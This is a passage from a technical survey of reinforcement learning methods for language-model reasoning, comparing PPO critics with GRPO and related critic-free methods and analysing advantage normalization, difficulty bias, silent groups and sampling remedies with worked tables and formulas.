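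Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a second problem to the critic's starting weights, which developers often copied from a reward model, as in RLHF. A reward model learns to score complete answers, and it tends to score unfinished ones lower the earlier they break off. A critic with these weights therefore predicts a higher reward as the answer gets longer, whatever the answer contains. Most temporal-difference errors are then positive, and the earliest tokens accumulate the most of them. With this bias toward early tokens, answers in the ByteDance team's runs became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME problems fell as soon as training began.

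### Counting the models

Lambert counts four models for PPO in RLHF: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the critic. A verifier replaces the reward model, GRPO removes the critic, and dropping the KL penalty removes the reference model.

| Setup | Models being trained | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward model, KL penalty | Policy, critic | Reward model, reference model | 4 |
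| PPO, verifier, KL penalty | Policy, critic | Reference model | 3 |
| GRPO, learned reward model, KL penalty | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 3 |
| GRPO, verifier, KL penalty | Policy | Reference model | 2 |
| GRPO, verifier, no KL penalty | Policy | None | 1 |

A model in training takes more memory than a frozen one because training also stores gradients and the optimizer's running statistics for each weight. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that a critic essentially doubles the memory needed for training. The table doesn't directly show GPU memory use, however. DeepSeek's training system, for example, moves most models out of GPU memory once their part of the step is over, and many systems keep an extra copy of the policy to generate rollouts.

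GRPO doesn't need a critic, but it must sample several answers to each question to compute a baseline. A critic can supply a baseline for a single answer. With 512 rollouts per step, PPO could therefore cover 512 questions, while GRPO with groups of 16 covers only 32. *SAPO* (2026), which proposes a single network for both policy and critic, adds that group estimates don't generalize. A group average applies only to its own question, whereas a critic can apply what it has learned from one problem to another.

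### From DeepSeekMath to R1

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 with a learned reward model, which they trained from their own base model. They argued against using a critic because it is large and hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. They also argued that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

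They limited answers to 1,024 tokens and set the KL coefficient to 0.04. They used each batch of 1,024 answers for only one update, so the importance ratio had little to correct.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The reinforcement learning questions related only to GSM8K and MATH, so the improvement on CMATH suggests that the gain extended beyond the training sets. But comparing scores before and after training cannot show that a group baseline works better than a critic would have.

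The Tülu 3 team still used a critic with verifiable rewards. According to Wei and colleagues, most open-source developers abandoned critics after *DeepSeek-R1* paired such rewards with GRPO, citing the critic's memory use, the simplicity of training without one, and its unreliable value estimates.

### DeepSeek's comparison with PPO

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* directly compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda=0.95$ but came close to it with $\lambda=1.0$.

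The supplement argues that PPO needs a search for the right $\lambda$ and a second large network to reach about the same score as GRPO. It does not claim that GRPO outscores a well-tuned PPO. Avoiding that extra work is a good practical reason to choose GRPO when training a model with 671 billion parameters. However, the evidence covers only one fairly small model and one benchmark. It also compares GRPO with the form of PPO that makes the least use of the critic, because at $\lambda=1$ the critic's intermediate predictions drop out.

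### REINFORCE, RLOO and REINFORCE++

GRPO is one of several methods without a critic. The oldest is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It usually uses a simple baseline, such as a running average. Lambert recounts that many early RLHF projects built on PPO because OpenAI was known to have used a variant of it for ChatGPT. According to Lambert, later projects got good results from REINFORCE-style methods, which use less memory and compute advantages more simply. The move away from critics therefore began before reasoning models.

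REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *TRCA* (2026) describes as a simple policy-gradient estimator, also samples a group and uses the mean reward of the other rollouts as each rollout's baseline. In the earlier group of 16 with four correct answers, a correct rollout is compared with 15 others, three of them correct, so its advantage is 1 − 3/15 = 0.80. For a wrong rollout, four of the 15 others are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 4/15 = −0.27. Subtracting the mean of the whole group instead gives 0.75 and −0.25, which differ from the RLOO values only by a constant factor. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation and adds PPO's clipping and a KL term to the loss.

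REINFORCE++ keeps PPO's clipping but normalizes advantages over the whole batch, so it can work with one rollout per question.

| Method | Baseline | Scaling | Rollouts needed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None, or a running average | None | 1 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other rollouts in the group | None | At least 2 |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | 1 |
| GRPO | Group mean | Group standard deviation | At least 2 |
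| PPO | Critic's prediction at each token | Often batch standard deviation | 1 |

A batch mean ignores how hard each question is. Suppose half of all rollouts in a batch pass, but 15 of 16 pass on one easy question. Before scaling, a batch baseline gives each correct answer to that question an advantage of +0.50, compared with +0.06 under a group baseline. Over many samples these large pushes mostly cancel, but within any one batch they add noise. (A variant of REINFORCE++ avoids this by subtracting the group mean first and then dividing by the batch's standard deviation.)

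### The cost of giving every token the same credit

In their usual forms for checkable rewards, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE give the correct steps in a failed answer the same negative advantage as the mistake. Successful rollouts that share those steps give them a positive advantage, so the errors partly average out, but this takes many samples. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) makes this its main objection to methods without a critic.

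GRPO can assign credit to individual reasoning steps without a critic. Shao and colleagues tried a version that used a reward model to score each step. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that ended at or after it. But this brings back a learned reward model, and DeepSeek later kept such models out of R1-Zero's training because of reward hacking.

VinePPO estimates the value of a point inside an answer without a learned model, by sampling several continuations from that point and measuring the share that succeed. According to *SAPO*, this removes the work of training a critic but requires generating more text. GiGPO, a method for agents, finds states that several rollouts have reached, such as the same page of a website, and compares what each rollout did next. *TRCA* notes that this needs no additional rollouts. The method depends on recurring states,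 which are easier to find in a website than in free-form reasoning.

### Critics repaired for long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues kept PPO but changed how they trained the critic. Before the main run, they generated answers from a fixed policy and trained the critic to predict the final rewards until its error was low. During the run, they used $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets, so the final reward reached every token undiminished, and kept $\lambda=0.95$ for the policy's advantages. The score on AIME rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0.

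They argue that the two values of $\lambda$ can differ without adding bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation does show that subtracting the baseline adds no bias. But when $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions for later states. Those predictions depend on the token chosen, so an inaccurate critic can still bias the gradient.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from the same company, added a $\lambda$ that depends on the length $l$ of the answer:

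$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With their $\alpha$ of 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, and three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's run on the same base model) | 47 |
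| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ values | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without its extra loss on correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without group sampling | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

These results are strong evidence that PPO failed on long reasoning because of how developers trained the critic, and that a good critic can compete with a group baseline. They are weaker evidence that the critic accounts for the ten-point lead over DAPO, because VAPO, unlike DAPO, also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that training, the lead shrinks to four points. VAPO also samples 16 answers to each question, as GRPO does. *VAPO* argues that critics have a higher performance ceiling because they assign credit more precisely and can generalize between problems, but one comparison on one benchmark is not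 enough to show this.

### The return of critics for agents

In agent tasks, the model takes many actions, such as running commands or opening files, and receives the environment's response after each one. Rollouts vary greatly in length, and a group cannot enter training until its slowest rollout has finished. By then, the policy that generated the other rollouts may be several updates old. Some environments also allow only one attempt at a task, so no group can be formed.

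Hou and colleagues therefore train on one rollout per prompt, as soon as it is complete, and use a critic as the baseline. To make the critic reliable, they pretrain it on more data, update it twice for every policy update and freeze its attention layers, whose gradients had been unstable. Their version of GAE also skips over text from the environment, since the model did not write it. They compared this method, SAO, with GRPO on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, using 128 rollouts per batch and the same limits on importance ratios for both:

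| Benchmark | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

A simpler baseline, the mean of the last eight rewards on the same prompt, performed reasonably well but was much worse than the critic. In this setup, the original VAPO collapsed, so the fixes that worked for long mathematical answers did not transfer without changes.

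Other recent work tries to improve the critic itself. *Bringing Value Models Back* found that the error of ordinary critics did not shrink reliably as the models grew, and that it varied a lot between random seeds. It proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. *FOCUS* (2026) samples continuations, as VinePPO does, but only from the states where they are likely to improve the critic most. With the same generation budget per step, it outperformed GRPO and VinePPO on legal reasoning, search and code-location tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, it scored 55.4, 7.2 points above the strongest baseline.

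### How batch size changes the comparison

The best reply on GRPO's behalf is that a critic's advantage shrinks as batches grow. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, using the same policy objective for PPO and GRPO. They describe each method by how well its gradient estimate points in the direction of the true policy gradient. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine similarity between the two is approximately

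$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the similarity that an infinitely large batch would reach and $\nu$ measures sampling noise. A critic tends to lower $\nu$, but its mistakes can also lower $c$. Larger batches reduce the noise and leave $c$ unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that PPO has $c=0.6$ and $\nu=100$, while GRPO has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 64 rollouts, PPO's similarity is 0.37 and GRPO's is 0.22. With 4,096 rollouts, PPO's is 0.59 and GRPO's is 0.81. The two are equal at 620 rollouts. In simulated control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could measure these quantities, the formula's predictions closely matched the observed similarities.

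The language-model runs followed the same pattern. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied every version at 1,024 and 4,096. On terminal tasks with Qwen3.5-4B, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. GRPO overtook only the version of PPO that relied most on the critic's intermediate predictions. Versions with $\lambda$ closer to 1 stayed level with GRPO at large batches.

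Which method needed less compute also depended on batch size. In the terminal task, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less compute. A critic is therefore most useful when rollouts are few and each takes a lot of compute, as is often the case for agents. Batch size may also explain part of SAO's lead, since Hou and colleagues used batches of 128.

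Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. The critics received information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions or grading tests, which many training pipelines do not provide. Each terminal setting also had only one training run, so the repeated evaluations do not show how much results vary between training runs.

The control tasks also cast some doubt on the usual explanation for why critics help. At every batch size, PPO with $\lambda=1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with the lightest use of intermediate predictions. PPO's benefit came from a better baseline at each point, and mixing in later predictions added almost nothing. Nobody has shown that the same holds for long reasoning.

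### What laboratories report using

In late 2026, the group baseline is still the usual choice for open models, but mostly inside a modified version of GRPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant baseline for training agents. According to the model card for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek trained separate specialists with supervised examples and GRPO. It then merged them by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. The card lists no changes to GRPO, but this isn't enough to tell whether DeepSeek used the 2024 form.

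Other labs have developed their own variants of GRPO. ByteDance's DAPO changes the sampling and clipping, and the Qwen team's GSPO computes importance ratios for whole answers. *APPO* (2026) traces CISPO, which changes how importance ratios are limited, to MiniMax's M1 model. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 and models from Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax among recent systems trained without a critic, though Kimi K1.5 and K2 used policy mirror descent, a different policy-gradient method from GRPO, according to horizon-llm's *OpenKimi*, an outside reimplementation.

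Hou and colleagues' asynchronous experiments show a practical reason for modifying GRPO. With only a raised upper clipping limit, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Stricter limits on the importance ratio kept it stable without a critic.

The clearest break with group baselines comes from Z.ai, where Hou and Li were interns. In February 2026, *GLM-5* presented new asynchronous algorithms for training agents. By July, the company had used SAO, which uses a critic and single rollouts, in agent training for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

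## Turning a group's rewards into advantages

GRPO turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction causes few problems, but the division changes what training maximizes, and with some kinds of reward it leads the model to wrong behaviour. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from those rewards.

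### A group of eight answers

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets two answers right. The mean reward is 0.25, and the average squared deviation is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by 0.433 gives an advantage of +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each incorrect one. These match the advantages in the earlier group of 16 with four correct because the proportion of correct answers is the same.

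If one of eight answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The rarer result always gets the advantage that is larger in absolute value. If all eight answers are correct, every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so all eight advantages are zero.

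For right-or-wrong rewards, a group of $G$ answers with $k$ correct has the standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

### The size of the update

An advantage of +2.65 suggests that one correct answer in eight produces an especially large update. In fact the update tends to be smaller than with two correct answers, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Let $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ be the direction in weight space that makes answer $i$ more likely, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the averages of $s_i$ over the correct and the wrong answers. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens, one question contributes

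$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,s_i .$$

Each of the $k$ correct answers has the advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and their directions add up to $k\bar s_+$. Together they contribute $\bar s_+$ multiplied by $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$. The wrong answers, each with the advantage $-k/(G\sigma)$, contribute $\bar s_-$ multiplied by the same number with a minus sign. Since $\sigma^2$ equals $k(G-k)/G^2$, that number is simply $\sigma$, and the update is

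$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

The update moves the model away from its average wrong answer and towards its average correct one, with strength $\sigma$. A lone correct answer has a large advantage, but it is only one of eight answers. Without the division by $\sigma$, every advantage shrinks to $\sigma$ times its size, so the strength is $\sigma^2$.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Strength with division ($\sigma$) | Strength without ($\sigma^2$) |
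|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The result is exact for any one group, but the length of the update depends on both $\sigma$ and the difference $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$, which also varies between groups.

### What the division does to the objective

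A baseline leaves the expected gradient alone if it does not depend on the answer being scored. The group mean fails this condition, since it includes that answer's own reward. The failure turns out to be harmless. Let $b_i$ be the mean reward of the other $G-1$ answers, which is RLOO's baseline. The rewards in the group then add up to $r_i+(G-1)b_i$, so

$$r_i-\frac{r_i+(G-1)b_i}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

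Subtracting the group mean from each reward gives RLOO's unbiased advantage times a constant, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the smaller advantages.

The standard deviation is different for every question, so no learning rate can make up for dividing by it. Let $p$ be the model's probability of answering a question correctly. Without the division, the expected update points along $\nabla p$, and training maximizes the success rate averaged over questions. In a large group, $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the division turns the update into

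$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\,\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

GRPO thus maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, while *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) credits Davis and Recht. The objectives with and without the division are both highest when the model solves every question, but they weight improvements differently. Raising a success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to the arcsine objective, while raising one from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. Without the division, each improvement adds 0.05.

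### Difficulty bias

Liu and colleagues identified this in 2025 as a question-level difficulty bias, in which questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong receive extra weight. They note that reinforcement learning often normalizes advantages, but usually over a whole batch, which treats all questions alike. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), drops the division by the standard deviation and also changes how the loss accounts for answer length. Their main comparison made both changes at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dropping the division.

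The bias is consistent with the table, where the evenly split group has the strongest update, because the extra weight is relative to Dr. GRPO. The update from a group with one correct answer in eight is 66% as strong as the update from an even split if GRPO divides by $\sigma$, and 44% as strong if it doesn't.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. In the limit of large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total update strength without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. At a group size of eight, however, the division raises the share from the extremes only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because most groups there are all correct or all wrong and contribute nothing. The bias in ordinary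 training is therefore much milder than in the large-group limit.

The extra weight helps if the aim is to improve on problems the model rarely solves. In a simulation with 6,000 problems, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so nothing learned on one carried over to another. Part of GRPO's lead may also come from larger steps, because $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. The formula also gives problems the model solves 95% of the time as much extra weight as those it solves 5% of the time, even though there is little left to gain on them.

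With real models and right-or-wrong rewards, the division may make little difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO with and without it on mathematics and found that it neither helped nor harmed.

### Where the division does harm

The same study found that dividing by the standard deviation clearly hurt performance when the rewards came from a learned reward model, which gives every answer a slightly different score. If the answers are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes that noise as large as a real difference in quality. Removing the division raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its creative-writing score from 61.1 to 68.1.

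Very rare correct answers cause a related problem. The squares of the normalized advantages always add up to $G$, so the random part of the update is about as large in a lopsided group as in an even one, while the useful part shrinks with $\sigma$. *TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, had this problem when strict length limits cut off most answers before they were finished. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's made training more stable.

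The most serious problem arises when the outcome itself is random. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of an event. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, which on average is highest for an honest forecast. Suppose the true probability is 75% and a group contains two forecasts, 75% and 85%:

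| | Event happens (75% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 75% | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.56 |
| Reward for forecasting 85% | −0.16 | −1.90 | −0.60 |
| Advantage of the 85% forecast, mean subtracted only | +0.06 | −0.26 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of the 85% forecast, also divided by $\sigma$ | +1 | −1 | +0.50 |

In a group of two, the higher forecast usually earns slightly more reward than the lower one, but occasionally earns much less. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these gains and losses the same size, which rewards overconfidence. The effect is less extreme in larger groups, but it has the same cause. When forecasts are above 50%, their rewards differ more if the event doesn't happen than if it does, so the division shrinks the higher forecasts' losses more than their gains.

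In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove the forecasts to the most extreme values available. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, using the results of real CRISPR experiments. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO, but 0.04 with PPO, RLOO or GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Accuracy hardly differed, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. The evidence is strong because the theory, the simulation and the real experiment agree. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents with GRPO, drops the division for this reason.

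For right-or-wrong answers, then, the division changes how training reaches the best policy, but for random outcomes it changes which policy training ends at. The final policy can also change when an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group, as with a bonus for diversity. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the division shifted the predicted final mix of answers by up to 0.19, and 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

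### Rewards with several parts

Many recipes subtract a little from the reward when an answer is too long or poorly formatted. Suppose four answers are all correct and the fourth loses 0.01 for length. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.9975 and a standard deviation of 0.00433. The first three answers get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. GRPO therefore penalizes this correct answer three times as hard as each wrong answer in the earlier group of eight with two correct.

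Without the deduction, every advantage in this group would have been zero. Small secondary rewards therefore determine the update from groups where correctness no longer varies, and such groups become more common as the model improves. The effect is most extreme in a group of two, where dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 1 or by 0.01.

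Dropping the division fixes this example, leaving advantages of +0.0025 and −0.0075, but it can also make a secondary reward too weak to have any effect. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format, and averaged five runs of each method:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
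| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO normalizes each reward separately before combining them, which keeps one from dominating the other. This still magnifies trivial differences within a single reward, so a small length penalty stays small only if its weight is applied after normalization.

### Silent groups

If the answers are independent, the probability that all $G$ of them get the same reward is

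$$P(\text{silent})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If a model solves a question 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. Their rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero. Averaged over the success rates in Big-Math, the probability that a group of eight has equal rewards is 44%. When Bay and Yearick instead drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, 43% had equal rewards.

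The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 95% of the time also gets nothing from 66% of its groups. This is how silent groups stall a run. The following figures assume a batch of 512 questions, groups of eight and the same success rate on every question:

| Success rate | Silent groups | Questions that still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 508 |
| 75% | 10% | 461 |
| 90% | 43% | 292 |
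| 95% | 66% | 172 |
| 99% | 92% | 40 |

Each step takes about as much sampling as before, but fewer questions contribute to the update, which becomes smaller and noisier. *DAPO* reports this pattern in a training run where the share of questions with only correct answers kept rising. This does the most harm when some hard questions remain unsolved, because their groups usually contain only wrong answers and so contribute nothing to the update either.

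Many of these groups give no training signal only because the sample is small. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 26.5% of a set of training questions correctly on one attempt, but solved 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. After 400 steps of training, the model got all four sampled answers right on 35.3% of the questions, but all 256 right on only 10.2%.

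*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes tracking the share of silent groups during training. (Its "advantage collapse" is another name for silent groups. The reward need not fall, so it is not the same as training collapse.) In GRPO runs on six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 28% and 45% of groups were silent. Over 245 configurations, which varied model size, difficulty and group size, the share in the first 100 steps predicted the final score on MATH:

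$$\text{final accuracy}=51.4-29.6\times\text{share of silent groups}.$$

Raising the share of silent groups from 20% to 60% therefore lowers the predicted accuracy from 45% to 34%. This share explains 62% of the variance in final accuracy, and tracking it takes no extra computation because GRPO already calculates the standard deviations. But this does not show that silent groups caused the poor results, since small models tend to have more of them and would probably score worse anyway. The study also found the best accuracy at sampling temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5. It describes a low share of silent groups as necessary but not sufficient.

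### Replacing silent groups

DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which generates groups for more questions than the batch needs and discards those in which every answer got the same reward, continuing until the batch is full. If 44% of groups are discarded, it has to generate about 1.8 groups for each one it keeps, and at 66% about 3. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling learned fastest but generated 3.5 times as many groups.

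*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling does not have to slow training, because each step already lasts until the few longest answers are finished. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, training reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling. Adding it as the last of several changes raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

Smaller experiments have not reproduced a gain of that size. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) reports an average of 70.6 on four mathematics benchmarks with this kind of filtering and 71.2 without it. Xiong and colleagues found 45.9 for DAPO and 45.3 for GRPO, but they had already removed questions that the starting model never solved in 16 attempts or solved too often, which may have left less for the filter to remove.

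One objection to dynamic sampling is that it discards the hardest questions. With groups of eight answers, a question with a 10% success rate is dropped 43% of the time, and one with a 1% success rate is dropped 92% of the time. Generating more groups from other questions does not help the model learn the discarded ones.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, describe another side effect of the filter. A wrong answer survives only if at least one other answer in its group is correct, which multiplies the average advantage of the surviving wrong answers by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$. With a 10% success rate ($p=0.1$) and groups of eight ($G=8$), this factor is 1.92, while the factor for correct answers, $1/(1-p^{G-1})$, is 1.00. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard questions the model learns more to avoid its mistakes than to repeat its rare successes. *Your Group-Relative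 Advantage Is Biased* (2026) derives a similar distortion and shows that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it.

The factors are correct, but they describe the average per answer. The advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero, so the total positive advantage of the correct answers is the same size as the total negative advantage of the wrong ones. It therefore doesn't follow that penalties dominate.

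The remedy still improved benchmark scores. Gan and colleagues doubled the advantages of correct answers whenever fewer than half the answers in a group were correct, which requires no extra rollouts. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, this raises the advantage of each correct answer from +1.73 to +3.46 and leaves the wrong answers at −0.58. With groups of 16, the method beat the best of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO by about 5 points on average over seven mathematics benchmarks, for both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not show whether the lead would last in longer training.

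Some filters save compute by predicting, before generating any answers, which groups will have identical rewards and therefore zero advantages. GRESO, for example, uses the rewards that a question earned in earlier passes through the data. Another method, KGPS, accounts for estimates of difficulty going out of date as the model changes. It needed 83% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). *Selective Rollout* (2026) instead waits until the answers are partly written and stops those in groups that seem likely to end up with identical rewards.

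### Larger and adaptive groups

A larger group is more likely to contain both correct and wrong answers. Bay and Yearick calculated how many answers a question needs before its expected update reaches a given share of what an infinitely large group would produce:

| Success rate | 90% of the large-group update | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
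| 5% or 95% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

A group needs roughly $1/(8\varepsilon p(1-p))$ answers to come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the large-group update, though this formula underestimates the number for small groups and extreme success rates. A group of eight produces 93% of the large-group update on a question with a 50% success rate, but only 54% on one with a 5% success rate. The table does not show whether extra rollouts are better used for larger groups or for more questions.

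Larger groups also have diminishing returns. On Big-Math, going from 8 answers to 64 reduces the silent share from 44% to 17%. It can never fall below 11%, because Llama solved those problems in all or none of its 64 attempts. (A few of them might still produce a mixed group in a larger sample.)

Adaptive methods generate more answers only where they need them. In the balanced version of Reinforce-Ada, the model keeps answering a question until it has produced enough correct and enough wrong answers, or until it reaches a limit of 32. Training then uses four of them, half correct and half wrong if possible. Xiong and colleagues compared this with fixed groups on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

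| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 45.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 46.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 47.3 |
| DAPO | 45.9 |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced | 47.6 |

The adaptive method matched groups of 16 while generating about as many answers as groups of 8 to 10. Each step still took 2.8 times as long as with groups of 4, because the model had to generate answers in several rounds. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the factor was 1.59, partly because updating the weights took up a larger share of each step. After about 300 steps, the number of answers sampled began to rise again, since the improved model rarely made the mistakes that the sampling was meant to find.

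*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It generates a few pilot answers per question, then generates the remaining answers only for questions whose pilot success rate falls within a chosen range. But a small pilot tends to miss hard questions. Four pilot answers to a question with a 5% success rate are all wrong 81% of the time.

Extra sampling can also be limited to questions the model has failed to answer correctly. In *EFRAME*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that groups of 20 beat groups of 5 but made each step take four times as long. They therefore used groups of 5 and generated another 20 answers, at a higher temperature, only for questions with no correct answer. They kept only the correct answers from this second round, discarding over 95% of what the model had generated. The full method, which also reuses rare correct answers in later steps,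 is considerably more complicated than GRPO or DAPO, and the gain was small. On four benchmarks that combine images and reasoning, it averaged 55.1, compared with 54.2 for GRPO and 54.5 for DAPO.

### Virtual samples

When too many groups in a batch have identical rewards, the ICML study's own remedy adds made-up ("virtual") rewards to those groups before computing the mean and standard deviation, without generating extra answers. If all eight answers in a group are correct and the method adds one virtual reward of 0.5, the mean becomes 0.944 and the standard deviation 0.157, so each real answer gets an advantage of +0.35. If all eight are wrong and the virtual reward is 0.1, each gets −0.35.

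These advantages don't reflect any comparison between answers. The update makes every answer in the first group more likely and every answer in the second less likely. The study acknowledges that this biases the gradient but argues that a biased update is better than none.

By its measure, virtual samples cut the share of silent groups from 28–45% to 11–18% and raised average accuracy roughly 4 to 6 points above GRPO's. But the baseline was weak, since GRPO lowered the GSM8K score of all six models, in one case from 86.3% to 65.3%. Even with virtual samples, five of the six scored lower than before training. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from limiting damage that a better-tuned GRPO run would have avoided.

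## Averaging over tokens and handling long answers

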